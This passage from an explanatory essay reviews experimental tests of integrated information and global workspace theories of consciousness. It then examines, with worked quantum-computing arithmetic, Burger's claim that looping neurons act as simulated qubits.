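The last set of predictions concerned connections between brain areas. IIT's supporters predicted that early visual areas (V1 and its neighbour V2) would stay synchronised with the areas that respond to faces or objects, in the fast gamma rhythm, for as long as the picture was visible. Dehaene's side predicted brief synchrony between those face and object areas and prefrontal cortex. Neither pattern appeared on the measure the two sides had agreed to use. There was some synchrony at the back of the brain, but it ended within 0.75 seconds, occurred only at slower rhythms,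 and was mostly a by-product of the initial response to the picture. The team also used an exploratory measure of whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. In recordings from implanted electrodes, this measure showed prefrontal connections at about the time Dehaene's side had predicted, but no lasting connections with V1 and V2.

| Prediction about | IIT | Global workspace theory |
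|---|---|---|
| Where content is found | Passed, though its supporters did not regard this test as critical | Passed for category, inconclusive for orientation |
| How content lasts | Passed, except that orientation faded | Failed, with no burst when the picture vanished |
| Which areas synchronise | Failed | Failed on the agreed measure, some support on the exploratory one |

The failed synchrony prediction is the result most relevant to loops. If V1 and higher areas have to keep exchanging signals for as long as someone sees a face, a lasting link between them should have appeared. The implanted electrodes found none, but this is weak evidence because only 12 of them were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. The MEG recordings, which don't have that gap in coverage, also showed no lasting link, although they blur neighbouring areas together. Lamme had not predicted gamma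 synchrony, so his theory did not formally fail, but the result is still discouraging for it.

The successful predictions are weaker evidence than the failed ones. Participants saw every picture, so the experiment can't separate activity that produces experience from activity that processes pictures whether or not anyone experiences them. Ferrante and colleagues accepted this limitation so that nobody could blame failures on faint stimuli. They also tested where each theory's supporters locate consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Tononi could therefore revise the location and keep Φ, and Dehaene could revise it and keep the workspace.

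That may be why the experiment settled so little. White writes in *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness* (2026) that no theory of consciousness appears to have been disconfirmed, and that it isn't clear how one could be. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) instead draws a lesson about measurement, and notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the same data.

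*An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) gives other researchers the MEG recordings from the first of the Cogitate team's two experiments. More collaborations have followed. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares IIT with two theories that treat perception as the brain's prediction of what is causing its sensations, ahead of a test by a consortium called INTREPID. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons much more freely than in people. None of these publications changes the verdict on IIT or global neuronal workspace theory.

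### Can anyone measure Φ?

The best-known evidence for IIT comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex and record the brain's electrical response at the scalp. In awake people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same everywhere. A score called the perturbational complexity index measures this difference, and doctors have used it to assess patients with severe brain injuries.

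IIT inspired this work, and the results fit the idea that consciousness needs both integration and variety, but they don't show that consciousness is Φ. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that the index is a proxy for Φ and not an approximation to it, just as economic output is a rough guide to living standards but not an estimate of them. They add that the workspace theory can arguably explain the results equally well.

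Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain, and Barrett and colleagues argue that at present nobody could. The calculation assumes that the present state of a system fixes the probabilities of its next state. At the scales researchers use to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the formula has no unique answer. The theory also requires a search through every possible way of dividing the system into units, from brain regions down to particles, and every possible time step. Researchers have applied the full method only to toy networks like the pair of units above.

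### The conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that integrated information theory gives enormous values of Φ to devices that hardly anyone would call conscious. One is a flat grid of simple logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. Every link runs both ways, so the grid is full of loops, and its Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even when all the gates are inactive. Under the theory, a large enough grid should therefore be more conscious than any person.

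Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. He replied to critics that a person staring at a blank wall experiences an expanse of space even though nothing happens, and that parts of the visual cortex have grid-like wiring. He and Andrew Haun developed the idea in 2019. In a row of five gates, for example, gates 2 and 3 can't be separated without breaking a connection, and neither can gates 3 and 4, so each pair counts as a patch and the two patches overlap at gate 3. Gates 1 and 5 have no direct connection and form no patch. Haun and Tononi argue that a full grid would experience space because the overlaps among its patches have the same structure as the overlaps among spots in a person's visual field.

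In a further defence, Barrett and colleagues argue that an inactive grid would experience an empty space that never changed, which they regard as a minimal form of consciousness however large Φ became. They suggest describing consciousness along several dimensions, such as average Φ, how much the contents vary over time, and how complex they are. This makes it easier to accept that the grid is conscious. But Albantakis and colleagues equate Φ with the quantity of consciousness, and if an enormous Φ can go with almost no experience, it's no longer clear what Φ measures, as Barrett and colleagues concede.

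The grid example damages Tononi's theory only to the extent that one trusts the intuition that a grid feels nothing. That intuition isn't an experimental result, and people have been wrong about other minds before. But Tononi's claim that a grid does feel something has no experimental support either, and a grid couldn't report an experience if it had one.

### The cerebellum

The cerebellum gives Tononi a better argument. It contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it or are born without it remain conscious and mainly have trouble with movement and coordination. Tononi attributes this to its wiring. The cerebellum consists of many small modules that work largely independently and pass signals mostly one way, so as a whole it should have little integrated information. The cortex has far fewer neurons, but they are densely interconnected. Supporters of IIT make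 a similar point about deep sleep and some epileptic seizures, in which people lose consciousness even though their neurons remain active and, in the seizures, fire intensely.

This is good evidence against any theory in which the number or activity of neurons is enough, and against the simplest view of loops. The cerebellum exchanges signals with the cortex through long circuits, so if any loop were enough, it should take part in experience. IIT can exclude it, because adding a weakly connected part to the cortex could lower φs, and only the system with the highest φs counts. But this is weaker evidence for IIT in particular, because Dehaene can say that the cerebellum lies outside the workspace. The facts about cerebellar damage were also known long before IIT, and its explanation rests on the general pattern of the wiring, since nobody has calculated Φ for the cerebellum or the cortex.

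### Is integrated information theory scientific?

The Cogitate team first announced results in 2023, and some news reports presented IIT as the winner or as the leading theory in the field. According to the Swedish science magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the coverage angered the neuroscientist Megan Peters, and Peters's former mentor Hakwan Lau began to draft a protest. This led to an open letter, signed by more than 100 academics, that called IIT pseudoscience.

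Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reprinted parts of the letter. Its signatories objected to the theory's panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present almost everywhere in nature, and said that the label "pseudoscience" should apply until researchers can test the theory as a whole rather than just "hand-picked auxiliary components". They did not claim that it lacked all intellectual merit. In a survey at the field's main conference, reported in Nautilus, nearly half of respondents rated the theory as definitely or probably promising.

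In 2025 the argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience*, where Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) restated the critics' case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the attack revealed a crisis in the dominant approach, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation and which IIT challenges. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and looked for lessons the field could take from the quarrel.

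Barrett and colleagues accept that the theory implies a version of panpsychism in which every piece of matter belongs to some conscious system, though usually one with next to no experience. They don't see this as a reason to reject the theory, because every account of consciousness has some implausible consequence. The objection about testing is more serious. The critics are right that the Cogitate experiment tested a claim about where in the brain Φ is highest. The claim that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects has had no experimental test. But Ferrante and colleagues say that the core of the workspace theory is also hard to test directly, and few people call that theory pseudoscience. Tononi's side also agreed in advance on results that would count against their own theory, and the experiment produced one of them.

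Barrett and colleagues distinguish a "strong" version of IIT, which includes the identity claim, from a "weak" version, which is only a search for measurable features of brain activity that track consciousness. Researchers can test the weak version with ordinary methods, and the magnetic-pulse experiments already support it. It doesn't imply that grids are conscious, but it also gives no reason to deny that a feedforward network is conscious.

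## How is a looping neuron supposed to act like a qubit and produce consciousness?

Burger's basic loop is a single neuron whose output returns to its own input, whereas the loops in Lamme's and Dehaene's theories run through many neurons, often in distant parts of the brain. Burger, a retired professor of electrical engineering at California State University, Northridge, takes functions that psychologists have described and designs neural circuits that could perform them.

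The hypothesis combines two ideas. In 2008 Burger proposed that conscious thought is a series of searches through memory. The comparison with qubits followed in 2011, and it plays a smaller part in the account of consciousness than one might expect.

### A pulse that keeps circulating

The looping neuron was first proposed as a way to store memories. A neuron's pulse lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron needs a way to keep its signal going if it is to remember something for years. In *Cognitive Architecture for Direction of Attention Founded on Subliminal Memory Searches*, Burger (2008) supposed that the neuron's output endings send their chemical signal back to its own dendrites, the branches that receive its input. Each pulse would then trigger the next, and the neuron could keep pulsing for as long as it lives. In *Artificial Brain Based on Credible Neural Circuits in a Human Brain*,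 Burger (2010) compared this circuit to a memory chip that engineers can write to only once.

Burger argued that the endless pulsing would use almost no extra energy because the neuron recycles the charges and chemicals that carry the signal, but this is an idealisation rather than a measurement. Burger's tests of the later circuits were also computer simulations of electronics, not recordings from living cells.

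A looping neuron stores one bit, with pulsing as true and silence as false. Burger (2013), in *Brain Theory From A Circuits And Systems Perspective*, calls it a recursive neuron and uses it as a simulated qubit. The time a pulse takes to go round the loop sets the neuron's frequency. If the trip takes 4 milliseconds, the neuron pulses 250 times a second, or at 250 hertz (Hz). Burger counts the highest frequency as true and rest as false, and treats a neuron pulsing at any frequency in between as holding both values at once.

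### Reading the neuron

To get an answer out of such a neuron, a sampling circuit opens for a brief window. It returns true if it catches a pulse and false if it doesn't. Burger, in *Long-Term Memory, Simulated Qubits, Physical Qubits*, a chapter of the 2013 book, gives approximate formulas for the chance of each answer. Suppose the window is twice as long as a pulse. If a pulse has width τ and the neuron runs at frequency f, the chance of reading true is

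P(true) ≈ 2τf.

One pulse arrives every 1/f seconds, so a window of length 2τ that opens at a random moment has a chance of 2τ ÷ (1/f), or 2τf, of containing the middle of a pulse. For a pulse 1 millisecond wide, the window lasts 2 milliseconds.

| Frequency | Time between pulses | Chance of reading true |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 2 ms | 100% |
| 250 Hz | 4 ms | 50% |
| 5 Hz | 200 ms | 1% |
| At rest | No pulses | 0% |

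The formula is approximate because a window can overlap only part of a pulse. It fits a circuit that responds when the middle of the pulse falls inside the window. At 250 Hz, a circuit that responded to any overlap would return true 75 per cent of the time, and one that needed the whole pulse would do so 25 per cent of the time.

The neuron's pulses arrive at regular intervals, so all the uncertainty comes from when the window opens. A circuit that read the 250 Hz neuron twice would get the same answer if the readings were exactly 4 milliseconds apart, and opposite answers if they were exactly 2 milliseconds apart. For the readings to behave like coin tosses, the window has to open at moments unrelated to the pulses.

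A high probability of true is also hard to reach. In 2010 Burger put the frequency of ordinary neural bursts below 100 Hz, and at that rate a 1-millisecond pulse gives true at most 20 per cent of the time. For such a neuron to give true every time, the window would have to last 10 milliseconds.

### Phase and the sphere

A second delay, between the loop and the neuron's output, sets the phase by changing when the pulses come out but not how often. At 250 Hz, where a cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, an output delay of 1 millisecond shifts the pulses by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. A delay of 2 milliseconds shifts them by 180 degrees, so they fall midway between the pulses of an undelayed neuron firing at the same rate.

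Burger draws the two settings as a point on a sphere, as physicists do for a real qubit. One pole stands for true and the other for false. Frequency fixes how far the point lies from each pole, and phase fixes how far round the sphere it lies. If height works as it does on the physicists' sphere, with the poles at 1 and −1, then

P(true) = (1 + height)/2.

The point representing the 250 Hz neuron is on the equator, at height 0, and the point for the 5 Hz neuron is at −0.98, just above the false pole. Changing a neuron's output delay moves its point around the sphere at a constant height.

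A real qubit's phase also has no effect when someone reads the qubit directly, so the simulated and real qubits agree up to this point. Burger acknowledges that phase generally doesn't affect the probability of reading true. Phase would matter only if a circuit could move points on the sphere suitably, as the Hadamard operation does for a real qubit. Burger doesn't claim a complete match, since simulated qubits cannot become entangled.

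### Why Burger avoided real qubits

Burger turned to qubits because ordinary logic seemed unable to explain some mental feats. In the 2013 book, Burger proposes qubit-like logic as a way to understand inspired judgements about art and truth, and Burger's 2011 article is titled *Qubits underlie gifted savants*. But a theory that put real qubits in neurons would have to answer the decoherence objection.

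This objection doesn't apply to a circulating pulse, which is an ordinary change of voltage with one definite position in the loop at every moment, whether or not anyone reads it. Noise can disturb the pulse's timing, but there is no superposition to lose. Burger describes simulated qubits as robust because they don't need a coherent quantum system. The book also discusses proposals for quantum computing in microtubules and for electron tunnelling, in which electrons cross a barrier that they couldn't cross under classical physics, but the simulated qubits don't depend on either.

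Supporters of Penrose and Hameroff can argue that something special about quantum physics accounts for experience. Burger cannot make this argument because the proposed qubits are simulated. If they explain consciousness, they must do so through what they compute.

### From simulated qubit to switch

Most of that computing relies on using the loop as a controlled toggle. A toggle changes state each time it receives a trigger, and a controlled toggle does so only if its control signals are all true. One of the two circuits in the 2013 book does this with logic in the dendrites. An exclusive OR passes on a pulse when exactly one of its two inputs is active. A trigger that reaches a silent neuron therefore starts a pulse circulating, and a trigger that arrives together with a circulating pulse cancels it. An AND lets the trigger through only when the control signals are true.

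Burger (2015), in *An New Type Of Artificial Brain Using Controlled Neurons*, connects many toggles to a shared line. Signals from long-term memory mark some toggles as sources and others as targets. Only false sources send pulses along the line. The targets can flip only while the line is quiet, so they can flip only when every source is true.

Two such steps are enough to add two one-bit numbers, A and B, with the help of a spare toggle, C, that starts as false:

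1. A and B are the sources and C is the target. C flips only if both are true, so it now holds the carry.
2. A is the source and B is the target. B flips if A is true, so it now holds the sum.

If A and B both start as true, C becomes true and B becomes false, so C and B together give 10, which is two in binary. Longer sequences add larger numbers, and many rows of toggles can run the same sequence at once. Burger values the loops mainly for this parallel arithmetic.

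The 2015 design does not use the mixed states for arithmetic, however. There the neuron works as an ordinary switch, with a pulsing output meaning true and silence meaning false. A source that read as true only half the time would make the sums unreliable.

### Searching memory

Burger explains consciousness as a cycle that repeats many times, with the arithmetic as one step. The cycle starts in short-term memory, a row of neurons in which each position stands for one attribute of a scene, such as a colour or an edge. In the earlier papers, these neurons keep firing for up to several seconds without any loop, because charge drains slowly from their dendrites. Some of the active attributes go to long-term memory as cues. Each image stored there has its own row and is recalled only if it matches every cue.

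In 2010 Burger gave the example of a hiker who memorises the landmarks at four intersections on the way to a beer stand in the forest.

| Intersection | Bushes | Conifers | Deciduous trees | Stones | Way taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Straight on |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Left |

The hiker sets off home and sees one bush, two conifers, one deciduous tree and two stones. These match only intersection 4, so the hiker recalls the turn taken there and reverses it. After too much beer, the hiker might overlook the bush, and the remaining cues would match intersections 3 and 4 equally well. Or the hiker might imagine fish beside the path. No stored image contains fish, so the hiker recalls nothing and has a mental block.

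A circuit that Burger calls the cue editor deals with the block by dropping cues and searching again, outside awareness. In the 2008 design, a counter with an irregular but fixed sequence determines which cues to keep. The 2010 design removes one cue at a time, in order. In the 2013 book, Burger proposes using simulated qubits for the job so that conflicting cues can be treated probabilistically.

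The hiker's case shows how that could help. Suppose each of the five cues passes through a neuron running at 250 Hz, so that each cue survives half the time. The search returns only intersection 4 when the fishes drop out and the bush and stones both remain, because intersection 3 also matches without the bush and intersection 1 also matches without the stones. This happens on 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of tries. Burger estimates tens of searches a second, so at 20 a second the search would find the right memory in less than half a second on average. Removing one cue at a time would be quicker, taking at most five tries, but it would never succeed if the hiker had imagined two false landmarks. Random dropping would still work on one try in 16.

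The simulated qubits in this model supply randomness to the search for memories. An ordinary circuit, such as the irregular counter of 2008, could supply something close enough to randomness for the search to work about as well without them.

### The stream of consciousness

A search often brings back several images, and a priority circuit selects one. In 2008 Burger proposed ranking images by brightness, emotional content, number of matched cues and how recent the experience was. In the 2015 design, each recalled image goes into its own row of toggles, where certain attributes are assigned numbers. Immediate physical danger has the highest number, emotional events a slightly lower one, and loud noises or flashes of light a lower one still. All the rows add up their numbers at the same time, and the image with the highest total overwrites the contents of short-term memory. If the fourth intersection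 also reminded the hiker of a snake, the snake would probably replace the directions.

The winning image then supplies the next cues, which bring back further images, and the cycle repeats. Short-term memory alternates between these recalls and new sensory input. A single neuron controls the alternation by feeding its output back to itself after a delay that Burger estimates at tens of milliseconds. In the 2008 version, an image loses importance as it fades from short-term memory, so another soon takes its place. Burger (2014) describes this kind of consciousness as flowing like a stream.

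In Burger's model, most searches never reach the stream. Burger suggests that dreams and daydreams are what people experience while the brain tries random solutions to problems that may have none. Burger also cites Benjamin Libit's recordings of brain activity around finger movements, which indicate that the brain often makes a choice before the person is aware of it. These recordings fit the model, but also any other theory in which unconscious processes prepare a choice, including Dehaene's.

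Burger treats the work of the looping neurons as unconscious. They store long-term memories, add up priorities and time the alternation between memory and the senses. Burger identifies consciousness with a short-term memory that, at least in the 2008 and 2010 papers, holds its images by the slow loss of charge. Burger's loops therefore help determine what an experience is about, but unlike Lamme's, they are not the experience itself.

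### Where an account of experience would have to start

Burger's short-term memory is much like Dehaene's workspace, since in both theories one item wins out over others and becomes available to memory and action. If Burger's model were right in every detail, it would explain why a forgotten name turns up unexpectedly, why danger interrupts a train of thought, and why one thought leads to another. In Block's terms, it would explain access consciousness.

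The philosopher David Chalmers classes such tasks among the "easy problems" of consciousness. They may be difficult in practice, but they concern how the brain performs some function, and according to *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, nothing is left to explain about them once someone has shown how the brain performs it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* quotes Chalmers's version of the hard problem: "Why is the performance of these functions accompanied by experience?"

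Burger's model answers this only by assumption. In the 2008 paper, short-term memory is "assumed to be the same as consciousness", and in 2015 Burger calls it a centre of "consciousness", with the word in quotation marks. To argue that they are the same, Burger would have to explain what sets the short-term memory neurons apart from the rows in the priority circuit, which hold images made of the same attributes but which Burger counts as unconscious. The two differ in use, since only the contents of short-term memory supply cues and lead to actions. Someone who thinks, like Dehaene, that consciousness is a kind of information processing could accept this as the whole difference. For Chalmers, the question would remain unanswered.

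The model also has trouble explaining why, as Burger observes, people perceive recalled images as less bright and less loud than the originals. Each attribute in the model is either true or false, so remembering red would put the same neuron in the same state as seeing it. Nothing in the circuit makes the memory dimmer, unless brightness is itself an attribute and recall leaves it out.

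## Can looping neurons compute what qubits compute?

Burger argues that simulated qubits can carry out certain quantum computations and outperform deterministic circuits, which always give the same output for the same input. Burger also makes specific claims about memory, identifying functions and a famously hard problem in logic, and arithmetic is enough to check most of them.

### Storing more than true and false

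The memory claim relies on each neuron having three settings: true, false, and an even mix that reads as true half the time. Two neurons can then hold any of 3 × 3 = 9 codes, and n neurons can hold any of 3ⁿ. Ten of Burger's neurons can hold any of 59,049 codes, compared with 1,024 for ten ordinary two-state cells.

The gain is real, but it comes from having a third setting, not from any resemblance to a qubit. A set of n memory cells with three voltage levels each also gives 3ⁿ codes. Each such cell or neuron stores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so ten neurons store about as much as 16 ordinary two-level cells. Burger's formula for the number of codes agrees with 3ⁿ for two and three neurons, but for four neurons it gives 73 instead of 81. It may leave out the eight codes in which three neurons are mixed and one is definite.

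A single sample can't distinguish a mixed neuron from a definite one, so the circuit has to sample repeatedly. If the samples come at unrelated moments, the chance that eight samples of a mixed neuron all match, making it look definite, is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. Repeated sampling works only because the neuron is classical and keeps pulsing undisturbed, whereas a real qubit collapses at the first reading.

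In the 2013 book, Burger goes further and suggests that the brain might store data in "probability space", because n neurons produce exponentially many combinations of true and false. Two neurons set to 50 per cent, for example, produce four combinations, each with a probability of 25 per cent. But two covered coins also have four equally likely combinations. To store data in the probabilities, a system must be able to set them independently. Separate neurons can't do this, because the probability of each combination is the product of the neurons' individual probabilities.

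### 2n numbers or 2ⁿ

Two numbers, frequency and phase, describe a looping neuron, so 2n numbers describe n of them. A general state of n qubits has one amplitude for every combination of 0s and 1s, or 2ⁿ in all. Ten neurons therefore need 20 numbers and ten qubits need 1,024 amplitudes. Fifty neurons need 100 numbers, and fifty qubits need about a million billion amplitudes.

Qubits that each have their own state also need only two numbers apiece, but the vast majority of the group's states are entangled. Jozsa and Linden point out in *On the role of entanglement in quantum computational speed-up* that superposition alone doesn't explain the difference, because a vibrating string can also be in several modes at once. Classical systems lack a way for *separate* objects to share one superposition. Whether Burger's neurons can do what qubits do therefore depends on whether the task requires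 entanglement, and a few famous tasks do not.

### One call instead of two

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch posed a problem that interference helps to solve. Someone supplies a device that computes a function f, which takes one bit and returns one bit. The task is to find out whether f(0) and f(1) are the same, without looking inside the device. An ordinary circuit has to call the device twice, once for each input. The modern form of Deutsch's algorithm, as described by Portugal (2022), in *Basic Quantum Algorithms*, needs one qubit and one call:

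1. Start with the qubit in state 0 and apply the Hadamard operation, which gives the amplitudes (1, 1)/√2.
2. Call the device. It reverses the sign of the amplitude for 0 if f(0) = 1, and the sign of the amplitude for 1 if f(1) = 1.
3. Apply the Hadamard operation again and read the qubit.

| f(0) | f(1) | Amplitudes after the call, times √2 | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
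| 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | 0 |

A reading of 0 means the two values are the same, and 1 means they differ. The algorithm doesn't reveal either value.

One qubit has nothing to be entangled with, so any wave with two parts can follow the same steps. *Quantum Entanglement and Quantum Computational Algorithms* (Arvind) uses a beam of polarised light, in which the vertical part of the vibration stands for 0 and the horizontal part for 1. Turning the polarisation through 45 degrees acts as the Hadamard operation, and a thin crystal plate reverses the sign of one part. At the end, a filter lets the light through if f(0) and f(1) are the same and blocks it if they differ. *Classical realization of the quantum Deutsch algorithm* (Vianna, Barros and Hor-Meyll, 2019) describes a version that a school laboratory could build from lenses and diode lasers. Its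 model represents two qubits as a grid of 16 squares, each on or off, and every operation only rearranges the squares.

So Burger's claim that simulated qubits can run a version of Deutsch's algorithm is reasonable in principle. Pulses are less convenient than light, however, because they have no negative half. Two trains of 250 pulses a second that merge half a cycle apart produce 500 pulses a second instead of cancelling. An exclusive OR would give the needed contrast, since it blocks two trains in step and passes two trains that alternate. But the circuit would then have to send a separate train through the device for each input, which is one call only in the sense that both go through at the same time. Portugal similarly argues that Deutsch's algorithm itself saves a call but no running time, because parallel classical processors could also evaluate both inputs at once.

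### Which functions can separate neurons identify?

In 1992 Deutsch and Richard Jozsa extended the problem to functions of n bits. The function is either constant, giving the same answer for every input, or balanced, giving 1 for exactly half of them, and the task is to find out which. With two input bits, a deterministic circuit may need three calls to the function. Arvind shows that two separate light beams need only one call. In this case Burger is right that a classical system with phases can use fewer calls than a deterministic circuit.

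The advantage disappears at three bits. There are 72 constant or balanced functions of three bits, and the device for each must put a different pattern of plus and minus signs on the eight input combinations. Portugal shows that n unentangled qubits can hold at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ sign patterns, which is 16 for three qubits. Most of the 72 functions therefore produce entanglement, and Arvind's beams can't represent them.

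Comparing the simulated qubits only with deterministic circuits also overstates their advantage. A classical circuit that picks inputs at random can solve the same problem quickly, because a balanced function soon gives both outputs. Portugal calculates that ten random calls give the right answer at least 99.8 per cent of the time, however many input bits there are. A deterministic circuit with 20 input bits might need 524,289 calls to be certain.

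The limit of 2ⁿ⁺¹ matches Burger's claim that n simulated qubits can identify 2ⁿ⁺¹ functions. Half of these functions return 1 when an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset of the input are 1. There are 2ⁿ such functions, one for each possible subset, and the other half give the opposite answers. The sign pattern of each function is a product of separate factors, one for each bit, so separate systems can hold it.

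Finding the hidden subset is the Bernstein-Vazirani problem, which takes n ordinary calls but only one quantum call. Meyer observes in *Sophisticated quantum search without entanglement* that interference alone is enough for this reduction. In *Optical implementations, oracle equivalence, and the Bernstein-Vazirani algorithm*, Arvind, Kaur and Narang achieve it with n beams of ordinary light. They split each beam, send one half through a plate that reverses its sign if the corresponding bit is in the subset, and recombine the halves. Light reaches the detector only if the bit is in the subset.

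This makes Burger's claim credible for the family, but the comparison with an ordinary circuit isn't quite fair. The ordinary circuit returns one bit per call, whereas the optical device has n plates that each hold one bit of the answer. Arvind and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such a device solves a different problem, and they design theirs so that it can also compute f in the ordinary way. The family is also tiny for all but the shortest inputs. It contains 8 of the 16 functions of two bits, 16 of the 256 functions of three bits, and 2,048 of the functions of ten bits, whose total number has 309 digits.

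### The function that is true only for 01

Burger's boldest claim is that simulated qubits can determine with one function call whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some combination of true and false values makes it true. Burger's example is "not A, and B", which is true only when A is false and B is true, that is, for the input 01. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that solutions are easy to check but hard to find in general.

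A quantum computer would begin with two qubits in equal superposition, so that the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 all have the amplitude 1/2. One call reverses the sign for 01. Leaving out the common factor of 1/2, the pattern is

(1, −1, 1, 1).

Suppose that two separate oscillators could hold this pattern. Call the first one's amplitudes a₁ for 0 and a₂ for 1, and the second one's b₁ and b₂. The amplitude for each input is then a product:

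a₁b₁ = 1, a₁b₂ = −1, a₂b₁ = 1, a₂b₂ = 1.

Multiplying the amplitudes for 00 and 11 gives a₁b₁ · a₂b₂ = 1, and multiplying those for 01 and 10 gives a₁b₂ · a₂b₁ = −1. Both expressions are the product of the same four numbers, so they must be equal, and no choice of frequencies and phases can satisfy both equations.

The closest patterns that the oscillators can hold each mark the wrong set of inputs. Reversing the phase of the second oscillator gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which marks 11 as well as 01. Reversing both gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which marks 01 and 10. Any function that is true for an odd number of the four inputs leads to the same contradiction. A satisfiability method that couldn't handle these functions would fail on the formulas that matter most, where only one input out of very many satisfies them.

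Even real qubits solve the problem in one call only in special cases. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum search algorithm that, after each call, replaces every amplitude with twice the average minus that amplitude. In the example above the amplitudes are (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and their average is 1/4, so the new amplitudes are (0, 1, 0, 0), and reading the qubits gives 01 with certainty. One call is enough for two variables, but according to Portugal, a search among N inputs with one solution takes about (π/4)√N calls. For 20 variables N is 1,048,576, and the search takes about 804 calls.

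Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that a quantum method that treats the formula as a closed box can't do fundamentally better than a number of steps that grows roughly as 2^(n/2). *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* corrects the popular idea that a quantum computer solves such problems by trying every input in parallel. A method that exploited the formula's structure could still be faster, but its speed would come from using that structure, not from one call to a box.

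Looping neurons could search in cruder ways. Two neurons set to 50 per cent would produce 01 in one try out of four, as two tossed coins would. With 20 variables and one solution, this method would need about a million tries on average. The brain could instead give every possible input its own oscillator, so that each could carry its own sign. Twenty variables would take about a million oscillators, and 37 would take 137 billion, more than the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

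In 2000 Ahn, Weinacht and Bucksbaum tried a version of this shortcut with a real quantum system. They stored information in eight energy levels of a caesium atom, which avoided entanglement because there was only one particle. They suggested that extending the method to 20 levels would be straightforward. Meyer replied that the levels crowd together as their number grows, so the lasers and measurements need exponentially finer precision as the problem gets larger.

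### Does a speed-up require entanglement?

These examples fit a general theorem by Jozsa and Linden about pure states, which amplitudes describe completely. If a quantum algorithm on pure states is exponentially faster than any classical one, the number of qubits entangled together must keep growing as the problem gets larger.

The proof depends on how many numbers a classical computer must track to simulate the qubits, and that number stays manageable without widespread entanglement. If no more than five qubits are ever entangled together, the computer can describe 100 qubits as 20 groups of 32 amplitudes, or 640 numbers, and update them after each step. If all 100 can be entangled, it may need 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, about 10³⁰.

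The theorem doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as solving the Bernstein-Vazirani problem with a single call. It also leaves open whether mixed states, which include covered-coin uncertainty, could give an exponential speed-up without entanglement. *On the Necessity of Entanglement for the Explanation of Quantum Speedup* (2011) discusses some apparent examples. Jozsa and Linden warn against treating entanglement as the source of quantum computing power. They argue that a different mathematical description of the same states would single out some other property as equally necessary.

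Neither reservation helps Burger, because looping neurons are classical whatever the status of mixed states. An ordinary computer can simulate them directly, with two numbers for each neuron and further numbers for the connections. This also weakens Burger's case that inspired judgement needs more than ordinary logic. If ordinary logic can reproduce everything looping neurons do without exponentially more time or memory, the neurons can't supply an ability that ordinary logic lacks.

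### A test for entanglement

Entanglement also has an experimental signature, which the physicist John Bell discovered in 1964. The most widely used version is the CHSH inequality, named after the initials of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two devices sit far apart. On each run, an experimenter reads the first in one of two ways, A or A′, and the second in one of two ways, B or B′. Every reading gives +1 or −1. Over many runs, the experimenters multiply the paired results, average the products for each combination, and calculate

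S = ⟨AB⟩ + ⟨AB′⟩ + ⟨A′B⟩ − ⟨A′B′⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for averages.

Suppose that each device carries a definite answer to both of its possible readings, whether or not anyone asks for it, and that the choice made at one device doesn't affect the other. For a single run, the sum is then

A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Each run therefore contributes 2 or −2, so the average S must lie between −2 and 2. Randomness doesn't change this, because a random device is a mixture of deterministic ones.

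Entangled qubits can exceed the limit. One example is the pair with amplitude 1/√2 for "both 0" and 1/√2 for "both 1". A reading at 0° means reading a qubit directly, and a reading at 90° means reading it after the Hadamard operation, with other readings in between. For this pair, quantum theory gives an average product equal to the cosine of the angle between the two readings. If A is at 0°, A′ at 90°, B at 45° and B′ at −45°, three of the combinations are 45° apart and each gives 1/√2. A′ and B′ are 135° apart and give −1/√2. S subtracts this term, so the total is 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83, the most that quantum theory allows.

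Two glued coins that always agree can reach 2 but no more, and the same is true of two looping neurons that share a rhythm but don't exchange signals during the test. *Existence, structure, and properties of quantum-like states* (Scholes, 2026) discusses an arrangement of classical light that appears to break this limit. But the two "bits" are different properties of the same light and can't be moved apart, so the correlation is local and Scholes does not count it as entanglement.

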